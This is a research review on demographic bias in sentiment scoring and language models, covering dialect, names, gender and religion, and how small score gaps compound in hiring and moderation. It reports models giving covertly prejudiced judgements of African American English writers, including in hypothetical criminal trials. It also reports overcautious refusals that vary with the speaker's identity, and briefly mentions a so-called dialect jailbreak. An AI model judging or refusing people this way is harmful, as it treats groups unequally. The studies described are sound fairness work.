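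Most of the tools were biased, but in different directions. Five gave higher scores to sentences about women and four to sentences about men. On religion, four favoured Hindus and five favoured Muslims. Only nationality produced a clear majority, with ten tools favouring Bangladeshis and two favouring Indians. A company that picks one of these tools for its accuracy therefore also decides which community will score lower, probably without knowing it.

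Over the whole data set, one tool gave significantly lower scores to sentences about Muslims, but one extreme pair, taken alone, would suggest that it was biased against Hindus. The sentence in that pair means "I talked to elder sister yesterday". Bengali Hindus usually say *didi* for an elder sister and Bengali Muslims say *apa*. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tool scored the sentence 0.00003 with *didi* and 0.99 with *apa*.

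Das and colleagues asked whether developers favour their own group and found no significant link between a tool's bias and its developers' gender, religion or nationality. But they had demographic information on the developers of only seven tools, too few to detect anything but a very strong pattern.

For *Bias Beyond English*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues worked with native speakers to rewrite Kiritchenko and Mohammad's templates in Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German. They tested for gender bias in all four languages. They also used the names of ethnic minorities and immigrant groups in German and Japanese, and first names typical of migrants in Spanish. To compare the languages fairly, they trained their own classifiers on the same amount of data in each, using Amazon reviews rated from one to five stars.

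Classifiers in the other languages tended to show more bias than those in English. The most biased were simple classifiers trained only on the reviews. When the group word in a German sentence changed from the majority to a minority, the simple classifier's rating often went from very positive to very negative. In Japanese, the rating often went from neutral to very negative. Classifiers built on a language model pre-trained on a large body of general text made many smaller changes to the ratings and were less biased overall.

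This seems inconsistent with the competition result, where the simplest system had almost no racial bias. The likely explanation is that a first name has almost no effect on a simple system's score if it hardly occurs in the training tweets. But even a simple system can attach a large negative weight to a word for an ethnic group if the word occurs in a handful of reviews and most of them happen to be bad.

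The ethnic comparisons also have a weakness. The researchers usually left the majority group unnamed, because people rarely mention it. In German, they compared "the conversation with him" with "the conversation with the Turk". The wording is natural, but the swap changes both which group the person belongs to and whether the sentence mentions a group at all. Some of the gap could come from mentioning a group.

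Companies that lack training data in a language often take a model trained on text in many languages, train it further on English reviews, and use it directly in the language they need. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues studied this kind of transfer in the same four languages and English. They found that these models were usually more biased than models trained in one language, and never less biased on race. The largest increase was in German. Gender bias favoured men or women depending on the language and the model, but on race, no model favoured the minority when results were averaged over all the pairs.

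Training starts from random numbers, and the same study found that models that differed only in those numbers were equally accurate on reviews but varied substantially in bias. Finding no bias in one version of a classifier is therefore little evidence that the next version will be unbiased, even if the developers changed nothing on purpose.

### Large language models

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, extended the method to prompted language models and to a far larger scale. They collected 1.9 billion data points from 16 models in English, Russian and Chinese, using four styles of prompt. They swapped the names of countries, 984 politicians and 1,200 companies. They did not test job applicants or other private individuals.

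The models had to do twelve tasks. In some, they had to identify the sentiment towards the named country, politician or company, and in others they had to judge things such as whether a government was credible. Each sentence contained enough evidence to settle the answer. If a country's funding claims collapsed as soon as partners asked for proof, the right answer was "not credible", whether the country was Sweden or Algeria.

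The score works in two steps. First, each possible answer gets a weight, for instance +1 for positive, 0 for neutral and −1 for negative. If a model gives these answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the raw score $s$ is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Second, the researchers compare this with the scores that the same sentence gets with all the other names:

$$\delta=\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all names and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2, then $\delta$ is 0.5. A country's final score is the average of $\delta$ over all sentences and tasks.

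Sweden scored highest at 0.62, followed by Denmark, and North Korea scored lowest at −1.26. Western industrialised countries averaged 0.28 and the Global South averaged −0.05. In every task, the richest countries scored above average and the poorest below. The gap was smaller for companies, with Western firms averaging 0.05 and firms from the Global South −0.02. Asking in Russian or Chinese narrowed the gaps but did not change which groups scored higher.

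These scores only compare countries with each other. Dividing by $\sigma$ puts every sentence on the same scale, even those where the name hardly changed the model's answer. A score of −1 therefore shows that a country did worse than others, but not whether the label would often have been different. The finding that poorer countries do worse is solid, but the practical size of the effect is uncertain.

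The gaps averaged 0.105 in larger models and 0.076 in smaller ones, so more capable models are not automatically fairer. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, reduced the gaps without reversing them. How much it reduced them is unclear, because the paper prints the same pair of figures for this effect and for a different measure. The study covered only models that anyone can download, 16 in all, because running so many queries on closed commercial systems such as GPT or Gemini would have cost too much.

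Other tests from 2026 cover ordinary people, but they measure outputs related to sentiment rather than sentiment scores themselves. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) is the closest. It tested how well four recent language models identified hate speech, and all four were 95% to 97% accurate overall. The researchers then changed only the target of each hateful sentence, using seven protected groups. Hy4's classification changed for 10.5% of the sentence templates, and MiniMax's for 0.9%. Hy4 would therefore protect some groups less than others from the same abuse, which the overall accuracy figures don't show.

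*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examines the tone of explanations that models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote for unfavourable decisions about borrowers, employees and students. In one case the explanations were warmer for girls than for boys. When the researchers relabelled the girls as boys and changed nothing else, the sentiment score fell from 0.44 to 0.36, the level of the actual boys. Another model, Mistral Large, wrote more negatively about younger students when given their age, and the score fell from 0.42 to 0.29. Such explanations could affect a later decision if a person reads them or another program scores them.

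Results on race vary with the task:

- Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six small models choose between two first names to fill a gap in a sentence. Over 300,000 answers, the models preferred names typical of white people, but race mattered less than gender, age or the popularity of the name.
- In *From Minds to Models* (2026), the average sentiment of GPT models' responses was 0.60 in the European condition, 0.45 in the African American one and 0.27 in the Middle Eastern one. With only 42 responses per condition and a lot of variation among them, the smaller differences could be chance.
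- *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) compared the tone of career advice for eight identity groups. GPT-4, by then an old model, showed no significant differences in sentiment. A LLaMA model showed larger ones.
- *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) found the opposite of the usual bias. When researchers kept a joke the same and changed who told it, models refused jokes by privileged speakers up to 67.5% more often, and rated them as more harmful.

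The last result suggests that developers have trained newer models to be careful about disadvantaged groups, and that this training can overcorrect. It also means nobody can infer the direction of a new model's bias from tests on old ones. None of these studies had a current model score the sentiment of a text about a person with a typically Black or white name, as the 2018 systems did.

### Do the results hold for real writing?

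Template sentences such as "I saw Latoya in the market" rarely appear in cover letters. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between templates and real text. Templates give researchers precise control but leave out most of the variety of real language. Real text has that variety but may already contain prejudice, which makes it harder to tell whether a bad score comes from the tool or the text. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also acknowledge other researchers' finding that rewording templates can change the result.

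Swapping words in real sentences avoids much of this problem, and several of the studies used both real and artificial sentences. Díaz and colleagues repeated their age test on 558 sentences they had written themselves and got results similar to those from the bloggers' sentences, so in their case, at least, artificial sentences would have led to the same conclusion.

The disability results also hold up in real posts. Venkit and colleagues used the Reddit and Twitter posts to rule out gloomy conversations as the cause, but the posts also serve as a check on their templates. VADER's average score was −0.27 for posts with clinical terms and 0.02 for posts with terms for people without disabilities. That gap of 0.29 is close to the drop of 0.25 in the templates. For TextBlob and everyday terms, the gap in real posts was 0.50, more than twice the drop in the templates. Google's tool, which showed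 little bias in the templates, averaged −0.09 for posts with clinical terms and −0.03 for posts with common adjectives, so here the templates understated the problem.

Venkit and Wilson explain in the earlier version of the study that the 4,201 scored sentences came from inserting different terms into only 70 Reddit and 141 Twitter sentences. With everyday disability terms, TextBlob's average score was −0.10 on Twitter and 0.31 on Reddit, where sentences with common adjectives averaged 0.51. A filter that rejects negative posts would have caught many of the tweets and few of the Reddit comments, although TextBlob scored sentences lower for disability terms on both sites.

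Elbouanani and colleagues made the most direct comparison of artificial and real sentences. They computed each name's score once from sentences written by GPT-5.1 and once from existing collections of news reports, tweets, financial texts and fact-checks. For two versions of Llama 3, the correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.98. GPT-5.1 had rewritten the real sentences that gave away details such as a politician's gender, but correlations this high would still be hard to explain if the bias appeared only in artificial sentences.

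These checks concern age, disability and well-known names. They make it more likely that the gap between "Ebony" and "Amanda" also exists in real text, but they do not measure it there. They also use only short passages, whereas an employer or visa officer may have a whole letter or years of posts. Elbouanani and colleagues say they do not know whether a longer text would weaken or strengthen the effect of a name.

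## How dialect and ways of writing change the score

In the tests so far, researchers changed a word that names a group or hints at one. Most people never mention their group in a cover letter or post, but many write in a way that is more common in one group than in others. Software that misreads this way of writing can give that group worse scores even if it treats every name and identity term as neutral.

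### Lower accuracy and a consistent shift

When software misreads a group's writing, it may make larger errors in both directions, scoring some texts too high and others too low. Or its errors may be mostly downward, which lowers the group's average score.

Suppose four people write texts with an intended sentiment of 0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6, and the software gets each one wrong by 0.3:

| Intended sentiment | Errors in both directions | Consistent shift downwards |
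|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.9 |

The errors in the second column cancel out, so the average is still the correct 0, while the shift in the third column lowers it to −0.3. If an organisation accepts only texts that score at least 0.4, one of the four should pass. In the second column the wrong text passes, and in the third none does.

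The usual measures of quality can miss the difference. The average size of the error is 0.3 in both the second and third columns. Correlation is even less help, because adding or subtracting a constant does not change it. The correlation between intended and actual scores is 0.76 in the second column and 1 in the third. So even if a vendor reports a high correlation for every group, the scores may still be shifted against one of them.

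### How software misreads a style

In African American English, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak, a second negative reinforces the first, as in "He ain't got no car." VADER gives "no" a value of −1.2, but multiplies it by −0.74 because "ain't" comes shortly before it. In this case the error raises the sentence's score to 0.22, while "He doesn't have a car" scores 0.

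Other features are more likely to lower the score. Some Black Americans use a slur for Black people among themselves as a friendly form of address, and "You're a fool" can be banter. A lexicon cannot distinguish either from an insult. Irony usually causes the opposite error, because it expresses a negative message in positive words. VADER gives "Great, another form to fill in" a score of 0.62.

People who learned English as a second language may use a word in a sense the software's developers did not expect. In Indian English, "I have a doubt" often just means "I have a question", but a word list that counts "doubt" as negative will lower the sentence's score. The same can happen to a young person who writes "I'm dead" about a good joke. There is little evidence on how a writer's age affects scores. Díaz and colleagues tested adjectives that word vectors link to age, rather than texts by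 older and younger people.

A trained classifier could learn all these usages if it saw enough examples. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites an estimate that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major collections of training text. The share is small partly because developers filter those collections with automatic quality and toxicity scores, which disproportionately remove text in the dialect.

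### Anger where there is none

The best evidence of a consistent shift comes from emotion recognition. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected 2.7 million tweets posted in and around Los Angeles between 2010 and 2014. They measured how many features of African American English each tweet contained, then had people label the emotions in 875 of the tweets, about half of which had many such features. They used only the labels from three Black annotators who speak the dialect for that half, and everyone's labels for the rest.

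Among tweets that were not angry according to these labels, SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, detected anger in 25% of those with few dialect features and 60% of those with many. GPT-4o Mini made this mistake much less often, about 12% of the time on average, but its rate was 2.8 times as high for tweets with many dialect features. It also missed joy four times as often in those tweets.

Overall accuracy figures do not show this. When GPT-4o Mini detected an emotion, the annotators agreed 55% of the time across all tweets and 57% of the time for tweets with many dialect features. It found 70% of the emotions the annotators had marked across all tweets and 69% of those in the dialect tweets. A developer who checked only these averages would conclude that the model handles the dialect as well as other English.

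The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The researchers counted an emotion as present if SpanEmo scored it 0.05 or higher. Such a low threshold tends to produce many false positives, and a higher one might give a different gap. Only one or two people labelled each dialect tweet. The two sets of tweets differed in content as well as dialect grammar, and either could have affected the result.

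Swearing seems to be part of the explanation. Dorn and colleagues estimated how strongly each dialect feature influenced the emotion labels. "Ass" as an intensifier, as in "some random-ass bar", had an average influence of 0.17 on the Black annotators' labels, 0.21 on those of annotators who do not speak the dialect, and 0.24 on the software's. For the reclaimed slur the figures were 0.17, 0.29 and 0.20, which puts the software closer to the Black annotators. On joy, anger and disgust, however, the software's labels generally agreed more with those of the annotators who do not speak the dialect, as one would expect if mostly non-speakers had labelled its training data.

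The researchers also ran the software on the full set of tweets and compared neighbourhoods. The larger the Black share of a neighbourhood's population, the more anger the software detected, with a correlation of 0.27. For the white share, the correlation was −0.51. Nobody labelled all these tweets by hand, so some of the pattern could reflect real differences in mood. An agency using such software to map public anger could not separate those differences from the software's errors.

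Other kinds of software also have trouble with the dialect: toxicity scorers flag it more often, and speech recognition makes more mistakes with it.

### Reviews by men and women

Research on gender has found that sentiment scores are less accurate for men's writing. In *Gender bias in machine learning for sentiment analysis*, Thelwall (2018) used TripAdvisor reviews of hotels and restaurants in England, written by people living in the UK. Reviewers also give a rating, so Thelwall didn't have to guess their opinions from the text. Thelwall trained classifiers to predict the rating from the text, using equal numbers of reviews at each of the five rating levels.

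For three-star hotels, the output of a classifier trained on 4,000 reviews by both genders correlated with the ratings at about 0.78 for women's reviews and 0.76 for men's. The gap is small, but it appeared in almost every comparison, even when Thelwall trained the classifier only on men's reviews. Training on reviews by one gender often helped a little, but never as much as doubling the number of reviews and including both genders.

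In *Gender bias in sentiment analysis* (2018), Thelwall found the same gap using lexicon software and attributed it to men expressing sentiment less explicitly. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) supports this finding, as its title suggests.

Because the software detects women's opinions more reliably, those opinions count for slightly more when a company uses it to learn what customers think. Suppose it finds that 50% of women's reviews are positive and 40% of men's. The product may appeal more to women, or the software may have missed some of the men's praise. Women would not necessarily benefit if an employer used the software to screen people, because it would also detect more of their complaints. Thelwall measured correlation, so the results cannot show whether either gender's scores are too low on average.

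The study also covers only part of the population. Thelwall inferred gender from first names and usernames, and had to discard about 70% of the data because the names were too short or ambiguous.

### Posts by people with depression

The difference in accuracy is much larger in a study of depression. Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, recruited 868 Facebook users in the United States, half of them Black and half white, with similar ages and the same mix of genders. The participants shared their status updates and filled in the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire on the severity of depression. The researchers trained models to predict the questionnaire score from the posts. This task relies on some of the same clues as sentiment analysis, including words for negative emotions, although the two are different.

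The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual severity for the more successful of two types of model.

| Model trained on posts by | Tested on white users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| White users | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black users | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a model accounts for, so the model trained on white users' posts accounted for about 15% of the variation in depression among white users and less than 2% among Black users. The lack of Black users' posts in its training data does not seem to explain this gap. As the second row of the table shows, a model trained only on Black users' posts did no better for them, and did better for white users.

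Earlier research had found that people with depression use "I", "me" and "my" more often. Rai and colleagues found this pattern among white participants but not among Black participants, who used these words more often overall, whether or not they were depressed. Software that relied on these words alone would therefore overestimate depression among Black users on average and fail to identify which of them were depressed.

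Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in ways they did not measure, such as tone of voice or speed of speech. De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, replies that the setting might explain the result. Facebook posts are public and give little context, and Black people who face prejudice may keep such feelings for private conversations. De Freitas also points out that the study used an older language model and that newer ones may analyze the posts more accurately.

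These are good reasons not to draw conclusions about Black people's language in general. They are much less help to anyone who wants to use the software, because public posts are what an employer or a government agency can see. If Black users do not reveal depression in those posts, a better model has little to find. Researchers could run newer models on the same posts to find out whether they narrow the gap.

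### What language models associate with a dialect

A sentiment score is supposed to describe a text, but language models also associate texts with particular kinds of people. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) measured these associations for African American English by adapting a method in which linguists play recordings of two dialects and ask listeners what the speakers are like.

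The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English, the variety common in schools and news media. One tweet, about waking up from a bad dream, began "I be so happy" and ended "cus they be feelin too real". The standard version has "I am so happy" and "because they feel too real". The prompt presented one version and continued along the lines of "a person who says this tends to be", without mentioning race. For each adjective $x$, the researchers compared the probability that the model gave it after the dialect version $a_i$ and after the standard version $s_i$, and averaged over all $n$ pairs:

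$$q(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x\mid a_i)}{P(x\mid s_i)}$$

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.02 after the dialect version and 0.01 after the standard one, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69, to the average. A positive average means the model associates the adjective more with African American English.

They did this with 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and also with 2,000 unpaired tweets in each variety, since real applicants do not write the same thing in two dialects. The results were similar. The adjectives came from a series of studies, begun in 1933, in which Americans chose the traits that they thought typical of various ethnic groups. The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the top five:

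| Who or what made the association | Strongest associations |
|---|---|
| People asked about African Americans, 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| People asked about African Americans, 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-4, with African Americans named | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
| GPT-4, with only the dialect as a clue | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

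GPT-4's associations were entirely positive when the prompt named African Americans and entirely negative when only the dialect indicated the group. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or nonstandard spelling could not explain the results. They tested eight features of African American English separately, such as "finna" for "about to", and each triggered the stereotypes to some degree.

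The researchers then asked the models to match the writers to 84 occupations. The models were less likely to associate writers who used African American English with any job. The jobs they associated least with the dialect included psychologist, professor and economist, which require a degree. The jobs they associated most with it included cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian. The more strongly a model associated a job with the dialect, the less prestigious the job tended to be, though the strength of the association accounted for only about 19% of the differences in prestige.

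The models judged invented criminal trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. They chose to convict in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases with African American English tweets and 22.8% with Standard American English tweets.

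Developers often use human feedback to make models less offensive. People rate a model's answers, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives the models associated with African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05 when the prompt named the group. When only the dialect indicated the group, the average went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be chance. The training therefore widened the gap between the two kinds of association, but there is no good evidence that it made the hidden prejudice worse. Larger models did show more hidden prejudice than smaller ones.

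The study measures how language models judge speakers, not how commercial sentiment tools score text. A model could correctly score the tweet about bad dreams as happy and still associate the person who wrote it with laziness. Hofmann and colleagues describe the job and trial results as evidence of allocative harm, but the decisions were hypothetical. The findings matter most where an employer asks a language model to judge the applicant instead of the text.

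### Newer models

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to text scoring. They used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets but asked three models from 2024 to rate the tweets themselves from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including politeness, rudeness, calmness and aggression. The models rated the tweets in African American English as less polite and more aggressive than the paired tweets with the same meaning.

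The gap was larger when the models rated both versions side by side than when they rated each one separately. This is worrying for employers who use a model to compare applicants, since most earlier tests presented one text at a time. However, the increase did not appear consistently in other versions of Llama, one of the three models.

Telling the models which dialect they were reading widened the gap further, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found more favourable associations when their prompts named African Americans. The results may differ because a prompt about African Americans resembles the questions that developers train models to answer carefully, while "this tweet is in African American English" mentions only a dialect.

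The problem extends beyond the United States. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten models on housing-related adjectives, such as those a landlord might use about a tenant. All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than Standard American English, and the associations were most negative for Nigerian Pidgin. The models associated each variety with different stereotypes, so correcting a model for one would not necessarily help speakers of the other.

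Haq and Saldías compared the effects of dialect and stated identity. They asked two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete 2,219 sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man. In others, the user stated no identity but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singlish (colloquial Singaporean English) or Standard American English.

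Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user claimed to be Black than when he claimed to be white. With the dialect instructions, refusals nearly disappeared. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", but their own counts suggest that, for African American English, refusals fell mostly because the user no longer stated his race, rather than because of the dialect. Nearly all the refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Gemma gave 630 of these when the user said he was Black, 116 with African American English, and 95 with Standard American English and no stated identity. Only Singlish, with 16, had clearly fewer than the standard version.

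Dialect also made the replies slightly more negative about the people they described. But this finding concerns the models' replies to users, not scores for the users' writing, and the only dialect in each prompt was one artificial sentence beginning "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this". Haq and Saldías cite more directly relevant earlier work, in which language models often distorted the sentiment of texts in African American English when processing them.

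### What would count as a fair reading

Two versions of the same tweet should get the same sentiment score, but two groups of people need not have the same average score. If one group has more to be angry about and writes more angry posts, software that gives both groups the same average must be scoring some posts incorrectly.

A better standard compares texts that express the same thing. Let $S$ be the score, $T$ the sentiment that the author actually expressed, and $a$ and $b$ two groups. There is no consistent shift if, for every level $t$,

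$$\text{mean}(S\mid T=t,\ \text{group } a)=\text{mean}(S\mid T=t,\ \text{group } b)$$

The errors around that average should also be equally large in both groups, or one group still gets less accurate scores. For emotions, this means comparing the groups' false positives and missed cases separately, as Dorn and colleagues did with anger and joy.

Finding $T$ is the hard part. Thelwall used the reviewers' own ratings, and Rai and colleagues used the participants' answers to a questionnaire. These are good standards because they come from the people who wrote the texts. Old tweets come with nothing similar, so Dorn and colleagues used readers who speak the dialect, which seems to be the best substitute. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement about anger was 0.71 among the Black annotators and 0.50 among the outsiders. But even the Black annotators disagreed sharply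 about some tweets, and no single score is right for those.

Developers can correct some of these errors once they know about them. Thelwall suggests adjusting the results separately for men and women, which requires knowing or guessing each author's gender. This can remove a consistent shift in a group's scores, but it can't supply missing information. For example, raising or lowering every Black user's depression score by the same amount would leave the correlation at 0.13. With a model that weak, the fair choice is not to score Black users.

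## How small score differences become unequal outcomes

Kiritchenko and Mohammad measured consistent gaps between groups, averaging at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether a gap of that size loses someone a job or an account depends largely on where an organisation sets its threshold and what it does with the result.

### The same gap at different thresholds

Suppose an employer uses software to score applicants' letters from 0 to 1 and selects people on this score alone. Groups A and B write equally positive letters, but the software scores group B's letters 0.03 lower on average. Within each group, the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.10. These are all assumptions for illustration, and the example also assumes that score gaps found in single test sentences appear in whole letters.

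To pass the top 10% of group A, the employer sets the threshold 1.28 standard deviations above that group's average. Group B's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower (0.03 divided by 0.10), so the same threshold is 1.58 standard deviations above it, and only 5.7% of group B passes. In general, if the threshold is $z$ standard deviations above group A's average, the gap is $g$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma$, the share of group B that passes is

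$$1-\Phi\left(z+\frac{g}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies less than $x$ standard deviations above its average. This gives the following results for a gap of 0.03:

| Group A passes | Group B passes | B's pass rate divided by A's | B's rejection rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7% | 0.57 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 38.2% | 0.76 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 83.7% | 0.93 | 1.6 |
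| 99% | 97.9% | 0.99 | 2.1 |

A bell curve thins out quickly towards its ends, so a small shift in scores greatly changes the proportion of people beyond a distant threshold. If the threshold is strict, a much smaller share of group B passes than of group A. If it is lenient, the pass rates are almost equal, but the employer rejects people from group B 1.6 times as often as people from group A.

A gap of 0.01, about the size of the usual racial gap in the 2018 tests, has a much smaller effect. When 10% of group A passes, 8.4% of group B does, a ratio of 0.84. When 90% of group A passes, 88.1% of group B does, so the employer rejects group B about 1.2 times as often as group A.

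The effect of a gap depends only on its ratio to the standard deviation. If most applicants write similar, politely positive letters and the standard deviation is 0.033, a gap of 0.01 has the same effect as a gap of 0.03 in the table. When a vendor reports that group averages differ by "only 1% of the scale," readers also need the standard deviation to judge the effect.

### The four-fifths rule

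The usual American test for such differences is the four-fifths rule, which dates from 1978. The EEOC (2024), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, says that a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate will "generally be regarded" as evidence of adverse impact. An employer can still defend the procedure by showing that it is a valid way to choose people for the job.

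In the example with a gap of 0.03, the ratio is below 0.8 unless the employer passes at least about 60% of group A. With a gap of 0.01, the ratio is below 0.8 only if the employer passes fewer than about 4%. So the same software can pass the test at one company and fail it at another. A vendor can therefore certify the software only for use with a particular threshold and set of applicants.

The 80% line has exceptions in both directions. If an employer picks three out of ten applicants from one group and two out of ten from another, the ratio is 0.67, but ten applicants per group are too few to prove anything, and the guidelines allow for this. They also let agencies act on smaller differences that are statistically and practically significant. Under the guidelines, evidence that justifies using a score as a pass/fail test may not justify ranking people by it.

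Under another provision, the agencies will usually not examine the parts of a selection process if the whole shows no adverse impact. A sentiment filter that rejects too many Black applicants could therefore escape attention if a later interview round favoured the Black applicants who remained, even though those the filter rejected never reached that round.

The rule also works poorly for content moderation, where nearly all posts pass. In the last row of the table, a site removes 1% of group A's posts and 2.1% of group B's. The ratio of the pass rates is 0.99, which looks fair, even though the site removes group B's posts at more than twice the rate of group A's.

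*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes an audit that tested applicant-ranking software with nine demographic variants. In every variant, at least 80% of the original top ten stayed in the top ten, so the software would have passed an audit modelled on the four-fifths rule. Measures of the rankings' stability and quality did raise some warnings, but one of these also applied to the unaltered applications, so it reflected a weak ranking rather than bias.

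The rule may not remain in effect. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law. The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive rules on the subject, and its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Auditors can still calculate the ratio, regardless of its legal status.

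### One vendor, many employers

An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer can apply to another, but this helps less if both employers buy their scores from the same vendor. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that the more components scoring systems share, the more often the same people will be rejected everywhere.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) tested this with data on about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The data come from pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. The study shows what happens when many employers rely on one source of scores, though these scores don't measure sentiment.

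Across all applications, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. The researchers then examined each position separately, as the guidelines intend. About 11% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of applications from Black applicants. Overall rates can hide such disparities. In the researchers' example, software that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses could still recommend men and women at equal rates overall.

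The same people also tended to be rejected repeatedly. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If each decision had been independent and had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been roughly 3%. One reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days. Some employers also shared a model, so a person who applied to two of them got the same score both times.

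For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which other researchers had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The number of applicants whom every company rejected was what one would expect if the companies decided independently. The comparison is limited because the fictitious applicants were designed to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even fair employers would tend to reject the same weak candidates. Without a measure of ability, Bommasani and colleagues could not tell how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

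Most of those rejections were avoidable in principle. When pymetrics scored a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models, each person got a recommendation from at least 52. But in a more realistic simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to reduce the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

Using many vendors does not necessarily solve the problem. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that several different algorithms can also shut out members of the same group, each in its own way. The tests of English sentiment software support this objection, since most systems shared the same racial bias. An applicant called Latoya would gain little if each employer picked a different system. Variety would help more in Bengali, where different tools favoured different religions.

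### Repeated screening and feedback

Small disadvantages also compound when one organisation screens people several times. Suppose an employer has four rounds with independent results, and each round passes 90% of group A and 83.7% of group B. The ratio of group B's pass rate to group A's is 0.93 in each round. After all four, 66% of group A and 49% of group B remain, a ratio of 0.75.

The effect can be larger in moderation, because people post often. Suppose the site that removes 1% of group A's posts and 2.1% of group B's suspends anyone who has three removals in 100 posts. If the removals are independent, it suspends about 8% of group A and 36% of group B, although the score gap is still 0.03. In reality, the removals would be concentrated among people whose style the software misreads most, which would change these figures and leave those people worse off.

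Past decisions can also shape future scores. For each role, pymetrics trained its model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database. Suppose an employer had chosen those employees from equal numbers of applicants in each group, using the strict threshold from the first example. Only 36% of them would come from group B, and a model trained to find similar people could learn to give higher scores to traits that are more common in group A. The employer would be unlikely to notice the mistake, because it never sees how the people it rejected would have performed. Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model, and Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether this feedback occurred there, so the effect is plausible but unmeasured.

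### Reviewers who follow the software

Many organisations leave the final decision to a person, who could correct a biased score. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people do this, using 528 participants in the United States. In each task, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men were about equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. Choosing three qualified candidates therefore meant choosing more from one group than the other.

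They did the first task without help. In the others, they saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system but that the researchers had actually set. The "moderate" bias matched what the researchers had measured when real language models ranked résumés, or reversed it. These are the results for high-status jobs:

| Recommendations | How often they favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
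|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| No white candidates | 0% | 9% |

The participants reproduced the software's preferences almost exactly when its bias was moderate, and resisted a little only when the bias was extreme. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor followed them to a considerable extent in some conditions. Taking a test of their unconscious associations beforehand shifted participants' choices by about 13 percentage points in some comparisons, but none of those differences was statistically significant on its own.

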